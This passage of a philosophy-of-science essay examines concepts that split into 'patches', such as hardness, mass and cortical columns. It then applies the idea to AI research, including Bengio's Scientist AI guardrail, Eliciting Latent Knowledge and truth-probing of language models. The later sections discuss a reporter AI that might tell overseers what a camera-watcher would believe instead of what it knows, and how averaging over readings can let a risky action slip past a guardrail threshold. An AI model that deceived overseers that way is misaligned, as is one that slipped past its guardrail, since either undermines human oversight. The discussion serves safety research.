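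This is good advice about hardness, and engineers follow it when they write "199 HV 10", but as a theory of concepts it puts boundaries in the wrong places. Brinell and Vickers tests can both give 199 for the same steel because both depend on its yield stress, yet under Bridgman's rule they define two concepts. Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance, is a more extreme example. In 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin listed thirteen ways to find it, from phenomena such as the viscosity of gases, the jiggling of small particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactivity. The results all lay between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. This agreement helped to convince physicists that molecules exist, but if each method had defined its own concept, the methods would not have been measuring the same number.

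A patch boundary can also divide uses of a single operation. An astronaut can put a bathroom scale under her feet on the ground and in orbit, but we can work out her mass from the reading only on the ground.

Later operationalists hold that operations fix only part of a word's meaning, and that two operations belong to one concept if their results agree wherever both work. By this test, Brinell and Vickers belong together, as do Perrin's methods, but scratching and indenting do not, because they disagree about quartz and pyrite. *Patchworks and operations* proposes that different uses of a concept also share a general reasoning strategy, which guides people who extend the concept. For hardness, the strategy might be to find some mechanical treatment that the material resists and measure the resistance. This helps explain why hardness seems to be one thing although no single property corresponds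 to it. But the two laboratories that disagreed about plastics X and Y both followed this strategy, so it does not settle which plastic is harder.

### Gaps that no definition closes

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that nearly all empirical terms have what he called open texture. Chemists can define gold as carefully as they like, but someone might still find a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it, yet gave off a new kind of radiation. The definition would not settle whether this was gold. Open texture differs from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already hesitate over small piles, and they could end the hesitation by ruling that a heap has at least 100 grains. No rule removes open texture, because nobody can foresee all the ways things might turn out to be strange.

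Negative temperatures fit this account very well. Physicists had an exact formula relating temperature to entropy, and for large ordinary systems it made no practical difference which states they counted to calculate the entropy. The choice mattered for the inverted spins of 1951. Water that cools into a glass and Wilson's rubies on their cold planet are similar cases.

Almost every empirical word has open texture, so open texture cannot explain why some words cause much more trouble than others, or where the trouble begins. It gives no reason to expect that very thin air between two plates will stop having an ordinary viscosity, whereas the mean free path does. Open texture also has little to do with why mineralogists' tests disagree on quartz and pyrite, since mineralogists have handled both for centuries.

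Haueis includes gold among his patchwork concepts, and it has surprised people in a way that Waismann's example does not cover. Gold particles about 10 nanometres across turn water red, and particles of 2 or 3 nanometres melt hundreds of degrees below 1,064 °C, the melting point of bulk gold. Every atom in these particles has 79 protons, so chemists did not have to decide whether they were gold, but they did have to stop inferring a yellow colour and a melting point from the word "gold".

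Waismann could answer that he argued only that no definition can rule out failure, and never tried to predict where words fail. He later came closer to Wilson by suggesting that language divides into strata, such as talk about material objects and talk about sense impressions, each with its own logic. The two accounts are compatible, and Wilson's adds a physical reason why a word fails where it does, which is that a simplified description stops working there.

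### Words that depend on the occasion

Whiting complains that Wilson neglects recent philosophers who had already challenged the classical picture, and lists Charles Travis among them. In Travis's best-known example, Pia paints the russet leaves of her Japanese maple green. When a photographer wants green leaves for a picture, Pia can truly say that these leaves are green. When a botanist wants green leaves to study their chemistry, the same sentence is false, although neither the leaves nor the meaning of "green" has changed. Travis concludes that a sentence says something true or false only on a particular occasion, and that its meaning alone never determines what it says.

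Of the five rival explanations, this one fits "red" best. A cook who asks for the red oil on the shelf and a guest who complains of a green smear of it on his sleeve can both be right. It also explains why "weightless" is true of an astronaut when someone is designing her chair but false when someone is calculating her orbit.

Travis's account does less to explain errors. An engineer who needs to know how far a gasket will give might test the rubber with a Vickers pyramid and report that it is harder than diamond. Travis can say that this report is false, given what the engineer wants to know. But the test works on steel and fails on rubber because rubber springs back after it is indented, and the engineer's purpose does not explain that. The settlers on the Moon raise a similar difficulty, because they weigh people for the same reasons as before and notice nothing unusual about the occasion.

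Travis can reply that an occasion includes the speaker's purposes and also the physical surroundings, even those the speaker doesn't know about. He and Wilson would then agree about most sentences, but someone would still have to study the surroundings to find out where a word begins to work differently. Wilson's case studies do this. Milkov traces the interest in situations of use back to J. L. Austin and Gilbert Ryle, who taught at Oxford in the 1950s, and thinks that Wilson rediscovered it. Wilson welcomes the comparison with Austin but does not accept ordinary usage as the final authority. He seems right, since surveying ordinary speakers would not have shown O'Neill in 1934 why a Brinell number predicts the strength of a steel bar.

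De Benedetto (2024) suggests that force, gene and hardness are goal-derived concepts, like "things to take on vacation". A passport, a swimsuit and a toothbrush have little in common except their use on the trip. Similarly, the various hardness tests may belong together because manufacturers want to know how materials stand up to contact. This plausibly explains why people group the tests under one word. It does not explain which tests work on which materials, because wanting a hardness number for rubber does not make the number from a pyramid indenter reliable.

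### Reference to several properties at once

Hartry Field's idea of partial reference, which Jackman used for the islanders' "ave", comes from a 1973 paper on Newton's word "mass". Relativity distinguishes two quantities that Newton could not have told apart. Rest mass, *m*₀, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass grows with the speed *v* of the body:

relativistic mass = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

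where *c* is the speed of light. For a bullet at 1,000 m/s the two differ by about six parts in a trillion, but at 60 per cent of the speed of light the relativistic mass is 1.25 times the rest mass. Newtonian physicists made claims about mass that cannot all be true of either quantity.

| Claim | If "mass" is relativistic mass | If "mass" is rest mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | True | False |
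| A body's mass is the same for every observer | False | True |
| Of two bricks at rest, the one that is harder to push has more mass | True | True |

Field argued that nothing settles which quantity Newton meant, and that Newton's word referred partially to both. On Field's analysis, only the third claim in the table is true, and the first two have no truth-value.

The use of "temperature" before 1951 may be an even better example. "Inverted spins have a negative absolute temperature" is true on the Boltzmann definition and false on the Gibbs definition, so on Field's view it was neither true nor false in earlier usage. His method also gives sensible results for comparisons of hardness. "Steel is harder than lead" is true on every reading, and "quartz is harder than pyrite" is neither true nor false.

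Partial reference leaves too many useful statements without truth-values. If "weight" refers partially to mass, gravitational pull and scale reading everywhere, then "she weighs nothing in orbit" is neither true nor false, even when a designer correctly infers from it that her chair needs no strength. A technician's statement that one rubber is harder than another would also lack a truth-value, because rubber has no yield stress of the kind that Vickers tests measure.

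The natural way to repair Field's account is to let a word refer to one property within each patch, and to several only where patches overlap, as they do for plastics. This works well, but it relies on patches, so Field's idea becomes part of Wilson's account rather than an alternative to it. The method also needs a list of candidate properties, which often becomes available only later, as with rest mass, which nobody in 1700 could have named. Field can accept this delay, since a word may refer to things its users do not know about, but the delay makes his analysis more useful to historians than to people deciding how to describe something new.

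### Columns in the brain

All of these tests used examples from physics and materials testing. Brandom asked whether patches occur only in such subjects, in every descriptive word, or in any word that people extend far enough. Milkov prefers the narrow answer. He thinks Wilson's project would be more appealing if Wilson stopped trying to reconstruct analytic philosophy and concentrated on engineering and applied mathematics.

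Brandom suggests that legal concepts could test the narrow answer. Judges and law professors have spent generations applying, criticising and extending "contract", "property" and "strict tort liability", and their published arguments record each step. He expects Wilson's account to fit these words too, but leaves it to others to check. If he is right, concepts can split into patches even when no one is using smooth equations to describe a world of atoms.

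Haueis (2020), a philosophical paper titled *The Death of the Cortical Column?*, carries out a comparable test in neuroscience by following the term "column", which Vernon Mountcastle introduced in 1957. Mountcastle studied the neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, and found vertical bands of neurons that responded alike to touch. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel extended the term to the part of the neocortex that first receives signals from the eyes. They described blocks of tissue 2 mm wide, called hypercolumns, which contain narrower columns for lines at different angles and for input from each eye. By the time they received a Nobel Prize in 1981, leading neuroscientists believed that the column was the basic building block of the whole neocortex in all mammals.

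Haueis reconstructs this belief as the claim that three features always occur together:

| Structure | Width | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercolumn | 2–3 mm | Responses shift in a regular sequence from place to place |
| Column | 0.5 mm | Neurons respond alike |
| Minicolumn | 0.03–0.08 mm | Vertical connections are stronger than horizontal ones |

If the three features always occurred together, a researcher who found uniform responses in a newly studied part of the brain could infer the other two. New techniques showed that the features do not always occur together. In an area that responds to visual motion, the sequences ranged from perfectly regular to chaotic. Rats have cells that respond strongly to lines at particular angles, but these cells do not form columns. About 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked the structures for separate input from each eye. Researchers who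 studied the minicolumns more closely also found horizontal connections at least as strong as the vertical ones.

Haueis therefore replaces "all three" with "at least one". A structure that has one of the features may lack the others, so the term "cortical column" now supports far fewer inferences. He finds no general definition that covers all its uses, which makes the term resemble "hardness".

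Mountcastle's own inference from rodents failed in this way. Rodents have barrel-shaped clusters of neurons, each with a clear wall around it and each responding to one whisker. He counted these clusters as columns and took them as evidence that columns have sharp boundaries across mammals. Critics replied that the clusters are cylindrical because whiskers are. In the star-nosed mole, which feels its way with a star of fleshy rays, the corresponding clusters are stripes that form a star.

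This history is strong evidence against limiting patches to engineering. It is weaker evidence that every word has them, because neuroscientists had extended "column" very far, from one brain area to the entire neocortex and from a few species to all mammals. Philosophers also tend to study words that scientists have already argued over. A fairer test would pick terms at random from textbook indexes and count how many split. Perrin's thirteen agreeing methods suggest that some would not. On present evidence, the middle answer, that words develop patches when people apply them more widely, is the most plausible.

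### When scientists should keep a patchwork

If "cortical column" has no general definition, scientists could stop using it. The philosophers Henry Taylor and Peter Vickers argue for eliminating such terms where they cause miscommunication and pointless debate, and for keeping the more precise terms that fall under them, such as "minicolumn". They point out that people can't have a verbal dispute about a word they don't use.

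Haueis gives two replies. The first is that specialists learn where each technique works. They learn, for example, that vertical electrode recordings reliably find uniform responses in the area for touch but not in the area for hearing. The second is that the narrower terms are not very precise either, so the same confusion could reappear with "hypercolumn". The second reply is better, since Mountcastle was as well trained as anyone and still misjudged the barrels.

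Haueis had already required reliable techniques, uniform domains and significant properties for each local use of a concept. For the column, he adds that scientists should drop the general word if evidence defeats every link between its uses. Some links survive, such as the finding that columns for different angles lie at right angles to the columns for each eye, so he instead recommends what he calls conceptual retirement. The term has permanently failed to identify a building block, as scientists created it to do, but it still helps them classify structures, and its history gives them reason for caution about the next candidate. Haueis (2026) treats concepts more generally as tools of brain research, alongside models and methods.

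Scientists sometimes decide that a patchwork concept should no longer be tolerated. Novick and Haueis (2021) studied two such decisions in *Conceptual Patchworks and Conceptual Housekeeping*. They conclude that a concept's structure alone never shows that it is defective, because this depends on the circumstances in which people use it. They also conclude that tolerating patchworks is the right default.

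Biologists call a bat's wing and a mole's forelimb "homologous" because both descend from a limb of a common ancestor. From the late 1960s, molecular biologists also called two proteins "60 per cent homologous" if they matched at 60 positions out of 100. Critics immediately objected that shared descent does not come in percentages. Most biologists tolerated the new use because overall similarity was then the best molecular evidence of ancestry. In 1987 eleven scientists made much the same objection in the journal *Cell*, and this time they largely succeeded. The two meanings differed as much as before, but biologists could by then read and align sequences easily and no longer needed the looser one.

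### One world behind the patches

Wilson explains a patch's success by a property in the world, such as yield stress in the case of the Vickers test on steel. Brandom asks whether Wilson is entitled to be confident in such explanations. Wilson pictures people with their instruments and interests on one side and the objective world on the other, and describes concepts as the outcome of a negotiation between them. But if people can think about a property only by using words that behave as Wilson says, it is unclear what they mean by the property itself. Brandom finds the billiard balls especially troubling. If the descriptions of a collision lead back to one another, he does not see why quantum mechanics should provide a secure foundation.

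On Wilson's account, whether a word applies depends partly on people's circumstances and interests. Whiting infers that what people can truly say about the world also depends on these things, and from this that what the world is like does too, a result he finds "alarmingly anti-realist". The second inference does not follow. The settlers' choice of balance determines whether their "weight" follows force or mass, but it does not affect what either balance shows when a 70 kg person steps on it. Likewise, the two laboratories that tested plastics agree about which plastic is stiffer.

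This answers Whiting but not Brandom, because "stiffer" also has a limited range. The Young's modulus of a plastic depends on its temperature and on how fast someone stretches it, and it belongs to a description of continuous matter, which plastic is not. A physicist can explain those limits in terms of molecules, but the molecular description has limits too. Wilson's comparisons hide this difficulty, because someone could look directly at the globe that an atlas represents or the knight that a suit of armour covers.

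The mathematics of maps offers Wilson a partial reply. Surveyors did not have to see the Earth from outside to learn its shape. On a flat surface the angles of a triangle add up to 180°. On a sphere of radius *R* they add up to more, and the excess, in radians, is

excess = area of the triangle / *R*²

A triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles. They add up to 270°, compared with 180° for a flat triangle. Surveyors who fitted enough local maps together would discover this excess and could calculate the Earth's radius *R* from it. No flat map shows the whole Earth without distortion, but the local maps and the rules for passing between them fully describe its shape.

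Patches can support realism in the same way, provided that the rules for moving between them give the same answer by every route. We get 70 kg for an astronaut's mass whether we use a beam balance on the ground, time her response to a push in orbit, or calculate it from the pull of gravity at a known height. Different methods also agree on the number of molecules in a mole. With hardness, however, starting from metals and starting from rubber lead to opposite conclusions about the same two plastics. Wilson can therefore be a realist about mass, yield stress and molecules while denying that hardness is one property.

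Wilson would have to justify this realism separately for each quantity, and it would not include a patch-free description of the world. Brandom suspects that talk of "the one way the world objectively is" may need a radical change of meaning. But the change could be fairly modest, since Wilson could use the phrase to mean whatever makes the different routes agree, without claiming that anyone will ever describe it completely in a single vocabulary.

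## Asking a world model about unfamiliar conditions

An engineer who asks an AI system about an unfamiliar material needs a correct account of how it behaves, and she needs the answer to use words such as "harder" in a way that makes sense for that material. The orbit experiment concerned the first need. It tested whether a network's world model, the part that represents how the world works, contained the right law. But even a perfect world model would not settle what an old word means in new conditions.

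This problem is easiest to see in Scientist AI, a project led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose the system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would have no goals of its own, and would only explain observations and give probabilities for answers to questions. The researchers want those probabilities to concern what is true rather than what people say is true.

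### Separating assertions from facts

A language model trained to continue text learns what people tend to write, including their mistakes. Scientist AI would first sort its training data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts. Nearly everything else counts as a communication act, a record that a person or organisation asserted something at a particular time. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The record is true because the society did claim this. Whether the claim itself is true is a separate, unobserved variable, and the system should give the claim a probability near zero.

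A system of this kind has a latent-truth world model, which treats assertions as evidence about unobserved facts. Suppose the probability that a new ceramic has a Vickers hardness above 100 GPa is initially 0.2. A laboratory would report such a value 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false. After one report the probability is

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

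It rises to 0.94 if a second, independent laboratory reports the same thing, but stays at 0.67 if a newspaper repeats the first report. Each record therefore has to include its source.

The system would weigh whole theories in the same way. A theory's weight is proportional to the probability of the data under that theory, multiplied by a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to state the theory. The system would answer a question by taking the weighted average of all the theories' answers. Nobody can list all the theories, so a neural network has to approximate this average.

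The 2026 version has a Predictor, which assigns the probabilities, and an Explainer, which suggests unobserved statements that might be relevant to a question. Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must suggest the truth of that claim as one possible cause of the record. LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded, announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, under assumptions about the training process. The paper specifies what the sorting of records must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for it.

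### One statement and one truth value

Each variable in the system names a statement and takes the value 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Bengio and colleagues require every valid statement to describe a determinate property of the world, as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" does. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" do not meet this requirement, so the system would convert them into records of what someone said or preferred.

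"This ceramic is harder than diamond" looks much more like the sentence about rain than the one about the best colour, because it has the grammar of a factual claim and people have settled many similar claims by experiment. But if Brandom is right that there need be no straightforward fact about which of two samples is harder, the statement may have no single truth value. Bengio's group does not discuss such cases, and Wilson's case studies concern human speakers and scientists, not AI systems. The criticism that follows is an inference from Wilson's account, and neither Wilson nor Bengio's group has made it.

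The group's 2026 paper allows for unclear questions by requiring the Predictor to have "semantic coverage", meaning it must not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data do. Any remaining ambiguity should appear as uncertainty in the answer. This is sensible when someone has an intended reading in mind. But a person who has only compared steel with lead has never had to choose whether "hard" means resistant to denting or resistant to scratching, so there is no intended reading for the system to recover.

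The 2025 paper also comes close to Wilson when it explains that a system with limited computing power could not use quantum physics to predict the properties of large molecules. Such a system would come to prefer chemical theories for those molecules, and biological theories for larger systems still. These theories are approximate and valid only within limits, and using them amounts to variable reduction. The design thus allows theories to be local, but it treats each statement as naming the same proposition wherever people use it.

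Bengio and colleagues expect the correct meaning of a statement to emerge because it has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and many people's claims at once. A single shared meaning is also the shortest way to account for this evidence, and a strange hidden meaning would take more bits to state. This is a good argument for most words, but when a word splits into patches, the preference for brevity can favor the wrong meaning.

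Suppose one theory uses a single rule to connect "harder" with a physical property, and a rival uses one rule for familiar materials and another for new ones. If the rival takes 20 extra bits to state, it starts with odds of about a million to one against it. Records from the familiar range do not change those odds, because both theories explain them equally well. If each record from the new range is eight times as likely under the rival, the rival becomes the more probable theory after seven such records. Without any such records, a perfect Bayesian calculation would apply the old rule to the new material with great confidence. Published disputes about hardness would probably supply enough records, but there would be none for a word that nobody has yet used in conditions where its usual rule stops working.

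The 2026 paper also requires every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable. This is reasonable for physics, since the same laws govern new and old ceramics. But the requirement does not determine which past mechanism the word "harder" should follow when past dents and scratches had different mechanisms but gave the same ranking.

### Two readings that average to one half

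Suppose someone asks the system whether the new ceramic is harder than diamond. On one reading, the question is whether it has the higher Vickers number, and the probability is 0.95. On the other, it is whether the ceramic resists scratching better, and the probability is 0.05. If both readings are equally likely, the answer is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5

A system that knew nothing at all about the ceramic would also answer 0.5.

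| What the system can predict | Vickers reading | Scratch reading | Average | Average after perfect tests of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 half the time, otherwise 0.5 |
| Both tests, fairly well | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 about nine times in ten |

The last column assumes that the two results are independent. A system that can't predict either result has good reason to recommend more experiments. In the second row, though, more experiments would probably change 0.95 and 0.05 to 1 and 0, leaving the average at 0.5. That average is misleading, because a buyer who needs a material that resists dents should be fairly confident in this one, and a buyer who is worried about scratches should look elsewhere.

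Information theory can separate the two situations. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer with probability *p*, measured in bits, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.5 this is 1 bit, and for 0.95 or 0.05 it is 0.29 bits. In the first row, the whole bit comes from not knowing how the ceramic will behave. In the second row, only 0.29 bits come from that, and the other 0.71 come from not having chosen a reading. A system that reports only the average doesn't show this difference.

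Greater consistency would not restore it. *Latent Coherence* tests whether current language models obey the law of total probability, which for unobserved possibilities *z* is

*P*(*X*) = Σ *P*(*z*) × *P*(*X* given *z*)

As *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains, a system that violates this law gives answers that depend on how someone breaks up a question, and Scientist AI's training would penalise such violations. But if *z* stands for the choice of reading, the calculation that produced 0.5 applies this same law, so a perfectly coherent system would give the same unhelpful answer.

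Bengio's group wants Scientist AI to act as a guardrail that blocks another AI system's actions when they are too likely to cause harm. The 2025 paper argues that averaging over interpretations keeps the guardrail from relying on a single reading of a safety rule. If an action is 95 per cent likely to break the rule on one reading and 5 per cent likely on another, and the two readings have equal weight, the average is 50 per cent and the guardrail would rightly block the action. Averaging protects less when the weights are uneven. Suppose one reading has a weight of 98 per cent and gives a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, while the other has a weight of 2 per cent and gives a 30 per cent chance. The average is about 0.7 per cent, so the action would pass a limit of 1 per cent. A guardrail that also checked each plausible reading separately would detect the 30 per cent chance.

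It is also unclear what the weights are probabilities of. When someone mentions a bank, a weight of 0.5 can express doubt about which kind she means. But if nothing she has in mind decides between the readings, there is no fact about which one she means. The system could instead estimate how likely materials scientists are to adopt each reading by 2030. That prediction is well defined, but an engineer who asks about hardness usually isn't asking how materials scientists will use the word in the future.

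### What a good record on settled questions shows

People usually judge probabilities by calibration. A system is calibrated if, for example, 90 per cent of the statements it assigns a probability of 0.9 are true. Checking this requires knowing which statements are true, so the check uses questions with settled answers.

Imagine that one system takes "harder" to mean more resistant to dents, and another takes it to mean more resistant to scratches. Both can be perfectly calibrated and give the same answers on 10,000 comparisons where the two tests agree, but they give opposite answers about quartz and pyrite. Their record on the 10,000 comparisons gives no reason to trust one system more than the other on a new material, and another 10,000 of the same kind wouldn't either.

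Failures on a new patch can also have little effect on an overall score. If a system answers 90 per cent of familiar questions correctly and gets every question from a new patch wrong, its accuracy falls only to 88.2 per cent on a test where 2 per cent of the questions come from the new patch. If nobody agrees on the right answer to a question, testers will probably leave it out, so it won't lower the score.

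Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. In their definition, the Predictor fails at caution when it is nearly certain but the ideal Bayesian answer is not. For a tolerance of 0.1, this means answering above 0.95 when the ideal probability is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when it is above 0.1. They show that, if the Predictor's answers converge on the ideal ones, enough training makes such failures rare among the questions people actually put to the system. They compare the remaining failures to established scientific theories that break down when experiments reach an untested regime. The ideal answer may also be wrong in such a regime, as in the example of the 20 extra bits.

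A record on past cases is still useful because it shows whether a system can handle the conditions those cases came from. A system that does badly there deserves little trust elsewhere. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, warn against treating quantities inside a model as if they were quantities in the world. They argue that decisions are more robust when people base them on estimates of real quantities with stated uncertainty than when people optimise within an imperfect model.

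### Consistency that a single ranking creates

A system might avoid the average by giving each material one hardness score. Its comparisons would then never contradict one another, because any list of numbers has an order. This consistency would not be evidence that the system understands hardness.

Training a system to be consistent could have the same effect if the training ignores which test each answer refers to. Suppose that, for the imaginary materials in the discussion of hardness, the best tests for some purposes show that P is harder than Q, Q is harder than R, and R is harder than P, and that the system gives each statement a probability of 0.95. If all three statements describe a single ranking, at most two can be true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.85. To repair this, training would have to lower their average to two thirds or less, making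 the system less certain of three statements that were each well supported by the relevant test.

The distortion is larger with only two materials. "Quartz is harder than pyrite" should get a high probability if hardness means resistance to scratching, and so should "pyrite is harder than quartz" if it means resistance to indentation. But if the system treats these as contradictory statements about one property, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

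The Scientist AI design does not have to make this mistake. Its questions have the form "how probable is *y*, given *x*?", and *x* can specify the test. Comparisons that leave *x* out could still introduce the mistake. Bengio's group recommends checking the system for consistency across paraphrases, translations, contradictions and entailments. These checks work well for most statements, but with words like "hard", a tester would first have to establish that the sentences being compared belong to the same patch. Otherwise she would mark correct answers as errors.

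### Model splintering

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, had already described related problems. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong introduced the term "model splintering" for what happens when a system moves from one imperfect model of the world to another and its old concepts no longer fit. *Technical model refinement formalism* defines a model by a set of features, a set of environments, and a probability distribution. Splintering typically occurs when a finer model replaces a coarse one, and a single situation in the coarse model corresponds to many in the finer one.

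Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, lists the successive theories of a gas as an example, from the ideal gas law through van der Waals's equation to quantum models. The first step already divides a concept. For one mole of gas in a container of volume *V* at temperature *T*, the two laws give the pressure as

ideal gas: *p* = *RT*/*V*

van der Waals: *p* = *RT*/(*V* − *b*) − *a*/*V*²

where *R* is the gas constant, *b* allows for the space the molecules take up, and *a* for their attraction. In the first law, the volume of the container is also the volume in which molecules can move. In the second, these are *V* and *V* − *b*. For carbon dioxide at 320 K in a 25-litre container, the difference is negligible, and both laws give a pressure of about 1.05 atmospheres. If someone squeezes the same gas into 0.1 litres, the free volume is only 0.057 litres, and the laws give 263 and 99 atmospheres.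 A question about "the volume of the gas" that had one answer in the large container has two in the small one.

Another of Armstrong's examples comes from a thought experiment about sorting objects in a factory. The workers know two kinds of object, blue furry eggs that contain vanadium and smooth red cubes that contain palladium. Armstrong asks about a red, furry egg that contains vanadium but, unlike the usual eggs, does not glow in the dark. A classifier trained on the usual objects may have relied on colour, shape, texture or metal, and each of these fits its training data equally well.

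This closely resembles Wilson's account, and Armstrong also uses the history of physics. But Armstrong's main concern is what an AI system should do with goals and values after its model changes. He wants to extend concepts such as human preferences in an acceptable way, and a bad extension could be dangerous. Wilson more often studies extensions that worked, such as the gradual use of "force" for fluids. The difference matters for a question about hardness because several extensions may be acceptable, and the person asking may need to know which one the system has adopted.

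### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a second problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. Thieves might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture stays the same. The AI's predictions might show that it represents the theft internally, and its developers want to train a "reporter" that tells them about it. If they train it on cases that people can check, the reporter might learn to translate what the AI represents or to say what a person watching the camera would believe, and it would give the same answers on those cases either way.

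Translation becomes harder if the AI's internal model contains nothing like a diamond or a vault. This is the ontology mismatch problem, in which the AI may describe the world in terms that do not match those of human questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method whose feedback depends only on an agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback during training is perfect.

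Bengio's group thinks its design avoids part of the difficulty, because users can ask directly whether a claim is true instead of asking what a person would say about it. Bengio grants in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that this does not fully solve the problem. He expects such a system to sometimes withhold what it knows, but not to lie.

An honest reporter would say whether the diamond is still in the vault, but an honest system could describe every dent and scratch in the ceramic and still have no fact to report about whether it is "harder". The engineer would still have to choose what "harder" means, though eliciting everything the system represents would give her what she needs to do so.

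### Whether a signal for truth carries over

One could try to bypass the wording by looking for a signal of truth inside a network. Researchers record a language model's internal activity while it reads true and false statements, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from that activity which statements are true. If one signal marked truth in every subject, it might also help in unfamiliar ones.

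In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements did badly on negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in 2024. They found that a statement's effect on the network is roughly

activity = average + *τ***g** + *τp***s**

where *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction **g** marks truth in both kinds of statement, while **s** marks it in reverse for negations. A probe trained only on ordinary statements cannot separate the two directions, so it learns **g** + **s**. For negated statements, the true and false ones differ along **g** − **s**. If **g** and **s** are perpendicular and equally long, (**g** + **s**)·(**g** − **s**) is zero, and the probe does no better than chance. Training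 on both kinds of statement lets the researchers isolate **g**, which worked much better.

The probe failed for the same reason that words do. Two signals agreed throughout the training range, so nothing there showed which one the probe had learned. Including cases in which the signals disagreed fixed the problem. This is easy for negation, because anyone can write negated sentences and mark them true or false. It would be more difficult for hardness, because people do not agree on how to mark the disputed comparisons. One could train a probe on steels, where most tests agree, and then apply it to plastics X and Y from the earlier example. The result would show which test the probe's signal had followed, but not which plastic is harder.

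These experiments used models much smaller than those of 2026, and larger models may represent truth more uniformly. The point about disputed comparisons applies regardless of model size.

### Four ways to improve the answer

A system could give a more useful answer about the ceramic in at least four ways. These suggestions and the test of them are inferences from the earlier cases, not proposals by Wilson or LawZero.

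- It can predict an instrument reading: "A Vickers pyramid under 10 N will probably leave a dent 13 micrometres across."
- It can give each reading of the question its own probability: "0.95 for denting, 0.05 for scratching."
- It can attach a range of validity: "This holds at room temperature, for dents deeper than 1 micrometre."
- It can flag disagreement: "The two usual methods rank these materials in opposite orders."

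The table applies them to three other cases, including one that nobody could have handled at the time.

| Remedy | A Vickers pyramid in rubber | The strength of a bar, from a dent 0.1 µm deep | Mass at 60 per cent of the speed of light, asked in 1700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument reading | Gives a correct width and a useless number | Gives a correct pressure, but not the strength | Makes the question clear, but the prediction is wrong |
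| Separate probabilities | Help only if someone lists stiffness as a reading | Do not help, since the reading is not in doubt | Do not help, since nobody knew of rest mass |
| Range of validity | Works | Works | Does not help, since nobody knew the limit |
| Flagged disagreement | Works if the system also predicts a durometer reading | Works if the system also considers a deeper dent | Does not help, since the known methods agreed |

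Predicting an instrument reading is the most reliable way to get a statement with one truth value. It also suits Scientist AI, which already gives measurements a special status. But the difficulty then lies in inferring from the reading what the material will do. If a system correctly predicted a Vickers number of 9,160 for rubber, an engineer who thought the number meant what it means for steel would still be misled.

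Separate probabilities would be easy to add. The Explainer might well generate "the ceramic has a higher Vickers number than diamond" as one of the unobserved statements behind the answer, and the design in the 2026 paper lets the system show such statements to the user along with the result. The system would then already have the numbers 0.95 and 0.05 before averaging them. The main drawback is length, because a question with four unsettled words, each with three readings, has 81 combinations. The system would therefore have to report only the readings that change the answer.

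A range of validity is the best remedy for a Stokes facade, where only the inferences fail. Sometimes the range can be worked out in advance from physics. For a gas between two plates, it depends on the mean free path divided by the gap. In ordinary air with a gap of 1 mm this ratio is about 0.00006, and engineers generally trust the usual viscosity equations up to about 0.01. At a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure the ratio is about 6, and a system that calculated it could warn that "viscosity" no longer supports the usual inferences, even if it had no data on gas that thin. When nobody understands why a rule works, as with Brinell's rule about the strength of steel before Tabor's work, the system can only report the range in which people have tested it.

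Flagging disagreement requires at least two methods that apply to the case. It works well for plastics, much as cross-checks between scales do in multiscale models. It fails where all the methods share a mistaken assumption, so agreement between methods is weaker evidence than disagreement, unless the methods are as different as Perrin's thirteen ways of counting molecules.

Together, the remedies cover each other's gaps fairly well in the first two columns. A sensible rule would be to give a single probability only when the plausible readings agree and the case lies within a known range, and otherwise to report the readings separately. Researchers could test this by training a system on metals and minerals, holding back all data on plastics, and then asking which of two plastics is harder. A good system would predict the stiffness and yield stress of each and warn that the two measures rank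 the plastics in opposite orders, without having to say which is harder.

### Whether context already settles the meaning

Users of language models might object that this problem has largely disappeared, because current models adjust to context very well. Someone who mentions gaskets will get an answer about how far rubber gives way, and someone who mentions a cutting tool will get one about wear. On this view, nobody needs a theory of patches, because the conversation determines which reading applies, much as Travis would say the occasion does.

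In most conversations, context shows which property matters, so it helps to tell a system why someone is asking. The system can also ask which property matters before it answers. But context helps only if it contains the relevant information. An engineer choosing a material for a completely new use may not know whether dents or scratches will be the problem, so she can't include that in her question. Context also doesn't help with errors that nobody involved has noticed. Brinell's successors could have described their purpose in full without revealing that a shallow dent overstates the strength of a bar.

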